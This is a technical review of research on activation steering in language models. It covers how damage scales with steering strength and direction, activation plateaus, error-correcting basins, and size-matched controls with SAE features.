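ΔCE ≈ ½α²·Σ π(x)·Var(M | x)

The sum runs over contexts, π(x) is how often context x occurs, and Var(M | x) is the variance of the log-odds over the possible next tokens. The variance is usually small when one token is nearly certain, so steering does little harm at first. The loss rises faster if several tokens are plausible and the steering vector favours some over others.

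The quadratic law is accurate only at small steering strengths. In the joy example, it predicts a rise of 0.0018 at a strength of 0.1, which matches the exact value. At a strength of 3, it predicts a rise of 1.6, but the exact value is 3.5.

The α² factor in this result depends only on steering strength. The variance depends on both the direction and the task, so two vectors of equal length can do different amounts of damage, and the same vector can affect arithmetic and law differently. The variance is a kind of importance, although it differs from both loss on removal and slope. It measures how much steering would shift probability among the answers that the task leaves open, and it can be large even for a feature that never fires on the task.

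The result has no first-order term, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". The term is absent because they assume perfect training, and any change to probabilities that are already exactly right makes them worse. A real model's probabilities are not exactly right on any given benchmark, so a small amount of steering could help.

Near-perfect training on the whole corpus wouldn't rule this out. *Why Steering Works* points out that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias term in the network. If training had set that bias to its best value, the average slope over all the training text would be zero, but individual tasks could still have positive and negative slopes that cancel.

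Taimeskhanov and colleagues call their result the first theoretical account of how performance varies with strength, but an earlier paper has a strong claim to that. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer, which can be written as:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·A·(1 + Bα²))

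P₀ is the probability without steering. A and B depend on the query, and B also depends on how strongly the injected vectors move the final layer. At first, the bound falls in proportion to α², while the guaranteed gain in the intended behaviour grows roughly linearly, so weak steering can improve that behaviour while lowering the bound only slightly.

Wolf and colleagues come closer to the size explanation because they assume that, on unrelated questions, steering acts as random noise on the scores of right and wrong answers. If a feature systematically favours wrong answers on some task, that assumption fails, and the feature matters in a way the bound doesn't describe.

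A third formula doesn't use a task's loss at all. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage as the average squared shift along all the features that the steering was not meant to change:

damage = δᵀΣδ

δ is the perturbation, and the matrix Σ records where the other features' directions lie. Damage depends on size alone only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the counterpart of equal curvature in the second-order expansion. Crowded feature directions break this condition even when all features count equally, and the researchers can also give some features more weight than others.

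In their experiments, Σ comes from the model's activations on ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the resulting damage score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This supports the formula less than it appears to, because stronger steering both raises the score and lowers accuracy, so the squared size of the perturbation alone might correlate almost as well. A better test would compare perturbations of the same size.

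### What happens at extreme strengths

In the simplified model the loss keeps rising without limit. In a real transformer it levels off, because each layer normalises its input before using it. However large αv becomes, the outputs of the later layers stay bounded, so αv eventually outweighs everything else in the residual stream. The final normalisation then removes its length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach:

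W·norm(v)

for large positive α, and W·norm(−v) for large negative α. The prompt no longer appears in the expression. On a multiple-choice test with evenly distributed answers, a model in this state would score 25% if its fixed output happened to be one of the letters, and zero otherwise.

At strengths this high, the steering direction still determines which tokens the model outputs, but the model loses all the information in the prompt on every task. Comparing features at these strengths would therefore hide the differences between them.

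### The check on eleven models

The eleven models range from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing each concept. The contrasting texts either expressed the opposite concept or came from the model under test when given an empty prompt.

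Next-token probabilities mostly behaved as predicted. Several tokens' probabilities rose and then fell while a few kept rising, and at a strength of 200 the most likely tokens usually suited the concept ("happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy). The match was worse in early layers. When the researchers steered middle layers, the tokens that came to dominate were generally not those with the highest log-odds. When they steered the final layer, where a single matrix comes closest to describing the rest of the network, the dominant tokens were those with the highest log-odds.

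To measure the concept's probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, and the results were cleaner for joy than for lying. One curve for evil spiked early and then dipped. The judge had been counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of the spike. Some non-monotonic curves may therefore come from the judge rather than the steered model.

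Across the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near zero steering strength and flat at large strengths. MMLU accuracy also fell with stronger steering towards evil.

These experiments support the predicted shape of the curve, but they don't test whether the variance formula predicts its steepness for each direction and task, which is the part relevant to feature importance.

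### Separating preference from utility

*Why Steering Works* starts from the measured curves instead of a solvable model. Its authors take a prompt, such as a request for a restaurant review, and prepare one answer that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. Let L₊ and L₋ be the model's losses on these two answers. They define:

preference log-odds = L₋ − L₊

utility log-odds = log[(e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)) / (1 − e^(−L₊) − e^(−L₋))]

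Preference is how much the model favours one answer over the other. Utility is based on the total probability of both answers, assuming they are equally competent and differ only in the concept.

Utility is a narrow measure of competence. It falls if steering makes the model favour a different but equally good review. The prompts also come from the same datasets as the steered concepts, so a drop in utility is not the same as damage to an unrelated task.

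To explain the curves, the paper assumes that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface. The validity factor D falls as steering moves the activation away from it:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/w)^(−r)

The factor is highest at α₀, where the steered activation is closest to the surface. The parameter w sets how quickly validity falls, and r sets the shape of the tail. All three take separate values for positive and negative steering. The two measures then follow:

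preference log-odds = (a + kα)·D(α) + b

utility log-odds = u·D(α) + c

The constants a, b, c and u are fitted, and D has separate parameters for each measure. The number k is the dot product of the steering vector with a direction that encodes the preference. When α is small, D is close to one and preference changes linearly. As α grows, D falls enough that the gain in preference can flatten or reverse, which gives a second explanation for non-monotonic steering.

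Direction affects utility mainly through w, which is large when steering runs along the surface and small when it leads away from it. Steering by the same amount in two directions can therefore do different amounts of damage because of geometry, even if the task relies on neither feature. The utility formula has no term like kα because the paper assumes that steering vectors are nearly perpendicular to the direction that encodes utility. This assumption excludes a direct effect of the steered feature on the task, so the model cannot be used as evidence that no such effect exists.

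The formulas fit well. For utility, R² (the share of variation that a curve explains) was between 0.96 and 0.99 across two models, three datasets and seven ways of changing the model's behaviour. But the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters, and many formulas with that many parameters would fit a smooth hump.

A harder test was to fit the curves on one set of questions and apply them to new ones. For steering vectors, utility R² was at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other, so a vector's curve is fairly stable across similar questions. Predicting w for a new vector before steering with it would test the geometric explanation more directly.

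Utility sometimes rose slightly under weak steering. *Why Steering Works* suggests that the unsteered activation was slightly off the surface, which would put α₀ away from zero. A direct effect of the feature on the task would produce the same pattern, since moving the peak of D also gives the curve a nonzero slope at zero steering.

### From difference vectors to SAE features

Neither paper tests SAE features. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave them to future work, but some of their results still apply. In the simplified model, adding αd for any decoder direction d adds αWd to the logits. The reweighting formula still holds if the token's entry in Wd replaces M(t). The results on the rise and fall of individual tokens and the quadratic growth of the loss also hold with this substitution.

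The guarantee that M is positive for the target concept's tokens and no others may not carry over to SAE features. It comes from how the difference vector is built, and a feature's label doesn't provide it. Without it, the target concept's probability may stop rising as steering strength grows. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* calls this a "mode switch" when the intended effect falls at least 30 percentage points below its peak while the text remains coherent.

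The result for extreme strengths applies to any fixed vector added at every position, so it covers additive steering with an SAE feature. Clamping the feature to a very large value has the same limit. Multiplying the feature's value does not, because it leaves the model's activation unchanged wherever the feature is inactive.

The formulas in *Why Steering Works* are flexible enough that they would probably fit the curves of many SAE features. The assumption that steering has no direct effect on utility is doubtful and would have to be checked for each feature and task.

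### What a strength sweep on one feature can show

Suppose damage equals k·s², where s is the perturbation size and k is the steepness for a given feature and task. Sweeping the steering strength of one feature changes s but not k, so damage follows a smooth curve whether k is the same for all features or differs between them.

The invented values of k below show the problem. All directions have length one:

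| If damage depends on | A, arithmetic | A, law | B, arithmetic | B, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Size and a direction's general harmfulness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Size and importance to each task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

Feature A has the same two curves in all three cases, so testing it at more strengths would make the curves more precise but wouldn't help identify which case is true. Telling the cases apart requires feature B, and distinguishing general harmfulness from importance requires both tasks.

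A good quadratic fit doesn't favour the size explanation either, since almost any smooth loss is quadratic near its minimum. The shape also isn't specific to steering, as *Why Steering Works* found similar curves from scaling up changes to a model's weights.

To compare features, researchers need to plot damage against perturbation size rather than the steering coefficient. At the same coefficient, a vector twice as long would do four times the damage under this formula, which would make its feature look more important.

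A sweep on one feature can still measure how a particular task responds to it. If researchers steer by the same small amount in both directions, the difference between the losses estimates the slope:

slope ≈ (L(s) − L(−s)) / 2s

The curvature cancels out of this difference. A clearly non-zero slope would show that the direction matters to the task at small strengths. A one-sided sweep could miss this effect if curvature dominates.

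Features can then be compared only at strengths where their curves can differ, because all the curves start at zero and many end on a plateau. One solution is to compare the strength at which each feature reaches a fixed level of damage. Khan and colleagues compared features this way for the intended behaviour, and when a feature never reached the target, they recorded its strength as beyond the tested range. Measuring damage the same way would give one number for each feature and task, provided that all the directions had the same length.

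## How sensitivity varies with direction

Benchmarks detect damage only when an answer changes from right to wrong. A perturbation curve is a more direct measurement, showing how much a model's later activations or next-token probabilities change as one activation moves further in a chosen direction. The experiment needs no test questions, so researchers can compare hundreds of directions on ordinary text.

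### Drawing a perturbation curve

The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a short text and record the residual stream at one layer, often an early one and at the last token.
2. Choose a direction and make a series of copies of the recorded activation, each moved further along it.
3. Put each copy back in place of the original and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how far the result is from the unperturbed run, and plot this response against the size of the movement.

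Researchers usually measure the response as the distance between a late layer's activations with and without the perturbation, or as the KL divergence between the two resulting next-token distributions. They then take the mean or median over many texts.

One way to move an activation is to add a multiple of the direction, as additive steering does. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, a study of the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, also tried rotating it:

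a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

Here a is the original activation, u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and the angle θ is the size of the perturbation. Rotation keeps the activation's length fixed, whereas adding a vector usually lengthens the activation as well as turning it, so a strong response could come from either change.

Straight-line paths can also cause problems by making activations very long or very short. In preliminary tests for *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, these paths were difficult to use because a block of layers did little to a very long activation except add a constant. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, moved from one natural activation to another. A straight line between two activations can pass through unusually short vectors, so they rotated the direction and gradually changed the length from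 that of the first activation to that of the second.

Steering strengths can be converted to angles, since a push perpendicular to the activation and s times its length turns it by arctan(s). If the push of 1,000 in the earlier Qwen example were perpendicular, it would turn the activation by about 32° on the prompt and 50° on the completion. The two methods still differ, because rotation multiplies the original activation by cos θ (halving it at 60°), while addition leaves it intact.

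### Activation plateaus

Around natural activations, the curve starts nearly flat, a stretch known as an activation plateau. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated GPT-2's activations in random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°, a move of 68% of the activation's length. The divergence rose immediately when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

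Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence, which has zero slope at zero perturbation, so its curve would start flat in any model. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) saw a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the last layer's output, where no later layers could correct the perturbation. They therefore preferred to measure the distance between late activations. That distance rises gently at first and then sharply, so sensitivity on a plateau is low but not zero.

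In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed close to its value for the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to its value for the second. When the prompts ended in a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. They interpret this to mean that prompts with similar continuations share a stable region, while dissimilar prompts occupy separate regions with a sharp boundary between them.

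Janiak and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Untrained models gave almost straight lines, so models learn the plateaus during training. The team saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

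Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its feedforward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately. Holding the output of these blocks constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention output made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had nearly the same curves. Each extra layer between the perturbation and the measurement flattened the plateau and sharpened its edge.

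*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) provides separate evidence that later layers suppress perturbations. After the researchers injected a vector, the displacement along that vector decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers, and the residual stream's direction moved back towards what it was without the injection.

### Thresholds and damage

If a plateau protects a model's output, damage has a threshold at the plateau's edge, like the one the basin hypothesis predicts, so it cannot be proportional to perturbation size or to its square.

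The plateau can also end sooner in some directions than in others. Suppose it ends at 20° in one direction and at 40° in another. A 10° rotation would do little harm in either direction, and a 60° rotation would do a lot in both. The choice of direction would make a large difference only between 20° and 40°, so an experiment that skipped this range could easily miss that difference.

A smooth benchmark curve doesn't rule out thresholds, because a benchmark run perturbs many thousands of tokens, each at its own distance from a threshold. If those distances were spread evenly between 10° and 50°, the share of tokens past their thresholds would rise linearly over that range, even if each token's response were a jump. The steep loss that O'Brien and colleagues saw between clamps of 10 and 12 is consistent with many tokens crossing their thresholds at about the same strength, but it could have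 other causes.

### The GPT-2 experiments of 2024

Early work seemed to show that plateaus end sooner in directions made of features. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's output changed earlier when they moved an activation towards another natural activation than towards an artificial one with matching statistics. A natural activation should contain a limited number of active features, so a push towards it would concentrate on those features.

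Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation x to a target t is t − x, so moving along it also subtracts part of the original activation. They replaced it with the difference between two other activations, which they call a mixture. Their tests added vectors of up to length 101 at the sixth layer, over about two million tokens. (Two natural activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.)

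Directions that contained −x changed the output more than mixtures of the same length. Whether the activations in a mixture were natural or artificial made little difference. Heimersheim has since said that the effect of including −x may largely explain the earlier result.

In the experiments, a random vector drawn evenly from all directions, as in the 2,304-dimension calculation, had much less effect than a mixture of two artificial activations. Natural activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The artificial activations copy this pattern, so their mixtures point mostly along directions in which the model's activations vary.

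Lee and Heimersheim then tested SAE features that were inactive in the text. Every group of features changed the output more than evenly drawn random directions did, but some groups changed it less than the mixtures did, depending on the SAE. Features from sparser SAEs, which use fewer features per token, had larger effects.

So the same feature can look special or ordinary depending on the control it is compared with. The effect of sparsity is also ambiguous. Sparser SAEs might find directions that matter more to the model, but Lee notes in a forum write-up of the work (2024) that their features might instead lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. The features tested were inactive, yet pushing activations along their directions still had a clear effect.

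"End-to-end" SAEs are trained to preserve the model's next-token predictions, either in addition to reproducing the activation or instead of it. Their features had no more effect than those of ordinary SAEs, and the features of one type had less. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that this type's feature directions are spread more evenly through the space, which would make them more like evenly drawn random vectors.

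SAE reconstruction error also did not look as unusually harmful against the new control. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbed GPT-2 far more than an evenly drawn random push of the same length. It generally did about as much harm as a mixture, though the match varied between layers.

Giglemiani and colleagues asked whether arbitrary combinations of SAE features behave like natural activations. They built synthetic activations by swapping each active feature for another that fires about equally often. In a second version, they also copied the cosines between the strongest feature and the others. They then pushed natural activations towards various targets, 1,000 times for each kind, and recorded the length at which the response rose most steeply:

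| Target | Average length at the steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Natural activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, with copied cosines | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, similar firing rates only | 24.8 |
| Random point with natural mean and covariance | 26.2 |

Distance to the target accounted for much of the apparent advantage of copying the cosines in matching natural targets. When the researchers measured each push as a fraction of that distance, the steepest rise came at 52% for natural activations, 56% for synthetic ones with copied cosines, and 55% for synthetic ones made of randomly chosen features. All these directions are also computed by subtracting the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies to them.

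A second test pushed the synthetic activations towards random points. Their plateaus were weaker than those of natural activations, even with the copied cosines. Steering also produces combinations of features that a text would not, so a steered activation might be more sensitive to further changes than a natural one, but the experiment did not test this.

### Feature-specific error correction

Because features overlap, each active feature causes small false signals along many others. To compute reliably, later layers would need to suppress this interference while still responding to real features, which would make the model more sensitive to some directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared single directions with mixtures of two to test whether models do this.

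The main experiments rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measure the response at layer 40, the second-to-last layer. They use 30 five-token web texts and take the median distance. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the two maximum responses. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the response passes this threshold.

They then rotate towards mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the push along each direction when the plateau breaks, each divided by the push that the direction needs by itself. (The push here is proportional to the sine of the angle.) They fit the exponent p in:

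xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If only the length of a perturbation matters, p is 2, and a mixture breaks the plateau exactly as soon as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a longer push. For two directions with equal thresholds, an even mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push that either needs by itself. The last column below applies this formula to the average exponents:

| Kind of direction | How they obtained it | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
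|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE feature | Decoder directions of the 33 most active features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | Optimised to change later activations as much as possible | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
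| Principal component | Directions in which natural activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | Drawn evenly from all directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The candidate features are above 2, while the controls are close to it. The random differences are the most informative control, because the researchers built them the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. The evidence is weakest for MELBO, whose interval barely excludes 2.

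The result for contrastive directions is consistent. The directions come from 33 concepts, including wealth, gender, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, in 318 pairs with little overlap. The average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the response measure or the source of the text, and when they added vectors instead of rotating. The result also held in five other models from different families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. As the researchers turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. They tested SAE features only in Gemma-2-9B, so the result for those features has less support.

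The effects are small, at a few percent of extra push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that these figures are underestimates because none of the directions exactly matches a real feature. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along test directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. The toy network differs a lot from a language model, so this result makes the argument plausible but doesn't provide a reliable correction.

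The second-order formula for KL divergence, ½ δᵀGδ, corresponds to an exponent of p = 2. When there are more features than dimensions, a matrix like G cannot make every feature direction more sensitive than all the mixtures. If the exponent is above 2, no such matrix fully describes where plateaus end, although it may be a good approximation at these exponents.

The result does not prove that models correct errors feature by feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention other possible causes, such as a general tendency of later layers to return activations to the surface where natural ones lie. They also searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

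### Absolute sensitivity

The exponent doesn't show which direction leaves the plateau first, because the fit divides each direction by its own threshold. Those thresholds matter more than the exponent for deciding whether size or direction causes the damage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one response threshold for all directions but abandoned it because the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive passed it at very small angles. Sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed between directions by up to a factor of about 70. Size alone cannot explain that range among rotations that all preserve the activation's length.

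SAE features may not be among the sensitive directions. In preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, the same research group found that contrastive directions, such as the one from English to Mandarin, produced a strong response at small angles. SAE features mostly needed much larger angles, about the same as for random differences between activations. This was true both of features active on the text and of features picked at random.

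That finding is compatible with the exponent of 2.28 for SAE features. Two features could each need as large a perturbation as a random direction to leave the plateau, while their mixture needs an even larger one. The two experiments also chose their features differently. But the preliminary results weaken the idea that a decoder direction is special to the model just because its feature has a clear meaning.

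The contrastive directions also had an advantage in those experiments. The researchers pushed English activations towards Mandarin, which removes English-specific content as well as adding Mandarin-specific content. An SAE feature's decoder direction may not remove anything that is present. Some of the gap could therefore have the same cause as the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2, though rotation excludes the part of the direction that lies along the original activation.

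### Steering between basins

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* followed activations around a full circle in OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and two Llama models. At each angle, the researchers measured how fast the output of a block of layers changes as the input moves around the circle. A basin is a stretch of the circle where this speed is low, which means that the layers squeeze nearby activations together.

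Pairs of natural activations had a barrier of high speed between them, while pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance generally had no barrier and shared a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs in all three models where this was tested, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching the mean and covariance of natural activations is therefore not enough to reproduce the geometry around them, which limits what an artificial control can represent.

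Some steering directions lead from one basin to another. Along a refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and activations from compliant answers in another. Moving only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. Steering usually applies a weaker push at every token. A single push might harm performance on other tasks less, but the researchers did not measure that.

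They tested the practical value of basins by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for the two languages at layer 16. Fixed-strength steering adds the same multiple to every token. The adaptive method instead finds, for each token, the point of lowest speed in the next basin along the vector and sets the strength to land there, up to a limit. For comparison, an "oracle" picks the best strength for each token after seeing the results. The table gives the share of 10,000 steered predictions that were Chinese, or clearly not Chinese, for each source of text:

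| Strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, not Chinese | Web text, Chinese | Web text, not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method did better than tuned steering on both sources by statistically significant margins, which supports the idea that the right strength depends on where the basin lies for each token. But the gain is modest. The paper's headline figure, a 19% reduction in non-Chinese predictions, is a fall from 8.2% to 6.6% on web text. On Wikipedia, the oracle beat the adaptive method by about ten times as much as the adaptive method beat tuned steering, so the position of the basin explains only part of the variation in the best strength.

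The test also measures only whether the next token is in the intended language. A push that lands in the Chinese basin could still produce the wrong Chinese word. If overshooting a basin causes damage, adaptive strength should reduce that damage, but testing this would require measuring the accuracy or coherence of the steered text.

### Average sensitivity and loss on a task

Perturbation curves measure how much a model's computation changes, whether or not the change makes its answers worse. KL divergence depends on how token probabilities change, not on what the tokens mean. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from "glad" to "happy" gives the same divergence as shifting 10 points from "42" to "43" if the starting probabilities are the same, but only the second is likely to make an arithmetic answer wrong. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares interventions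 at equal KL divergence on neutral sentences, with the caveat that interventions matched this way may still disrupt a particular task by different amounts.

Averaging over text also removes information. Lee and Heimersheim use the average KL divergence, assuming that perturbations along functionally important directions change the output more on average. A direction that matters only for arithmetic would look unimportant by this measure because it would have little effect on most web text. The measure would also rate a direction as important if perturbing it were generally harmful.

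Equal rotations in different directions have very different effects, so the curves are good evidence against the view that size alone determines the damage. They don't separate a direction's general harmfulness from its importance to each task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested English and Chinese Wikipedia and computer code, and the exponent stayed above 2. But the exponent leaves out each direction's threshold, so it would stay the same even if the most sensitive direction on code were among the least sensitive on Wikipedia. Comparing the thresholds across kinds of text would show whether the directions' sensitivity ranking changes.

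These experiments also differ from the benchmark studies in their settings. Most perturb one token at an early layer and measure the effect at the same position, while steering usually acts on every token of a long text. Changes below the threshold at each position could add up through attention, and an early wrong word can cause errors in the rest of the answer. Steering along a direction with a wide plateau in a five-token prompt may therefore still do damage over a full page of reasoning.

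## Steering controls matched for perturbation size

Researchers use a size-matched control to test whether steering vectors of equal length damage a model's text equally. They steer the model with the vector of interest, then with a vector of the same length in another direction, and compare the outputs.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made a detailed comparison of this kind in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They worked mainly on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, steering layer 20 at every token of the prompt and answer. Three of their six prompts invite reflection, for example "What's a question that fascinates you?". The other three ask for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre. They picked features that fire more strongly on reflective answers, so harm to the practical answers is a side effect.

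### Equal pushes along two features

Every direction in the study has length one, so a coefficient of 1,000 gives a push of length 1,000 whatever the feature. The standard detector counts an output as degenerate if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row or repeats one character 21 times in a row. These are the shares of degenerate outputs for two features, with 72 outputs behind each figure:

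| Feature | Push of −1,000 | Push of +1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| Metaphysical questions | 0.0% | 88.9% |

Size alone can't explain these results, because all four pushes had the same length and were tested on the same prompts. The damage depends as much on the sign of the push as on the feature. Curvature at the starting point contributes equally for both signs, so it can't explain why pushing along the metaphysics feature does so much harm in only one direction.

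The detector exaggerates the contrast because it misses text that repeats whole phrases. Steering by +1,000 along a feature for AI self-disclaimers triggered the detector in only 2.1% of outputs, yet the outputs' lexical diversity (the ratio of distinct words to all words) was 16% of normal. In a blind review of the most strongly altered outputs that had passed the detector, all were judged degenerate, including some from the art feature.

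Another common measure, the average surprisal of the steered text under the unsteered model, can fall as the damage gets worse, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features at once, doubling the strength raised the share of degenerate outputs from 4.2% to 30.6% but lowered the surprisal from 1.41 to 1.04.

A large change in the output can also be harmless. On Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a self-disclaimer feature at strength 200 raised the share of reflective answers written as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Lexical diversity stayed at 98% of normal.

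### One feature, three features and 50 random directions

The main comparison on Qwen uses three kinds of push of nearly equal length. The first subtracts 1,000 times the direction of a philosophy-of-mind feature. The second subtracts 500 times the sum of three directions, for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, and has a length of about 955. The third is a control that subtracts 1,000 times a random direction, repeated for 50 random directions. All three kinds of push lengthened the residual stream by a factor of 1.50 to 1.58 on average, with a cosine of 0.64 between the original and steered vectors.

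| Push | Placeholder text | Degenerate | Diversity, relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Random direction | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Placeholder text keeps the layout of an answer but fills it with invented words and codes. One soup recipe had the title "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and attached the code "Vc. 100+" to its main ingredient. Random pushes usually left the task recognisable. In a pilot with five random directions, 31 of 40 soup recipes kept their structure and mentioned tomato or olive oil.

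The real gap is probably wider than the difference in counts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen read all the flagged outputs and found that all seven joint outputs contained real placeholder text. Of the six random outputs, three contained ordinary English brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", two were loops and one was borderline.

However, the placeholder detector favours this result. It looks for bracketed codes in capitals and for strings of the form "Vc. 100+", and the second rule seems to be based on something the researchers had seen in the joint outputs. The detector would miss a different kind of nonsense produced by steering in a random direction. Random steering did twice as much damage as either of the others by the standard detector, and as much as the single feature by lexical diversity.

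### What a comparison at fixed size can show

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the loss of coherence depends on the pattern of directions and not on magnitude. Their results support the claim about pattern, but they cannot rule out an effect of magnitude because the experiment held magnitude fixed.

Steering strength had a large effect in their own sweeps. When they subtracted the three Qwen features at coefficients of 500, 1,000 and 1,500, the detector flagged 4.2%, 30.6% and 51.4% of outputs. On Gemma-2-2B, adding three features at coefficients of 100, 200 and 400 made 0%, 58.3% and 100% of the practical answers degenerate. Direction and size both matter, as the second-order expansion implies.

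The study also claims that steering along feature directions damages performance on unrelated tasks, while steering along random directions by the same amount does not. On Qwen, this holds only for placeholder text. Random steering reduces the text's lexical diversity by a third, which is damage by ordinary standards.

### Three features against any three features

Perhaps subtracting any three features would have emptied the recipes. To check, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen built five other sets of three from features that are active on practical answers and have no special link to reflective ones. They matched the sets on overlap and total length, then subtracted each at the same coefficient of 500:

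| Set of three features | Total length | Placeholder text | Degenerate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | 956 | 9.7% | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Unrelated A | 961 | 0% | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| Unrelated B | 948 | 0% | 8.3% | 0.77 |
| Unrelated C | 943 | 0% | 15.3% | 0.69 |
| Unrelated D | 964 | 0% | 54.2% | 1.17 |
| Unrelated E | 948 | 0% | 8.3% | 0.39 |

None of the 360 outputs from the unrelated sets contained placeholder text, so the effect is specific to the reflective set. But every unrelated set produced more degenerate outputs than the reflective set.

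This table is better evidence against the size explanation than the placeholder counts are. The sets of SAE features it compares have nearly identical total lengths, yet their degeneration rates vary by a factor of 13 on a detector unrelated to placeholder codes. The ranking of the sets still depends on the measure. Set D has the most degenerate outputs but a more varied vocabulary than unsteered text, while set A has the lowest diversity.

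### Are the three features jointly necessary?

Subtracting any one of the three features at 500 leaves the practical answers intact, but subtracting all three removes their content. The study also takes this joint result to mean that the features must be individually replaceable but jointly necessary for writing with real content.

Two problems weaken this argument. First, a single feature at a coefficient of 500 gives a push of length 500, about half the length of the joint push, and at 1,000 each feature alone broke the engine explanation. Second, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also subtracted the features in pairs at 500 and got intermediate results, with most recipes and tyre instructions readable but every engine explanation broken. Based on the overlaps they report, the pairs had total lengths of roughly 700 to 790, so the damage grew with length as well as with the number of features.

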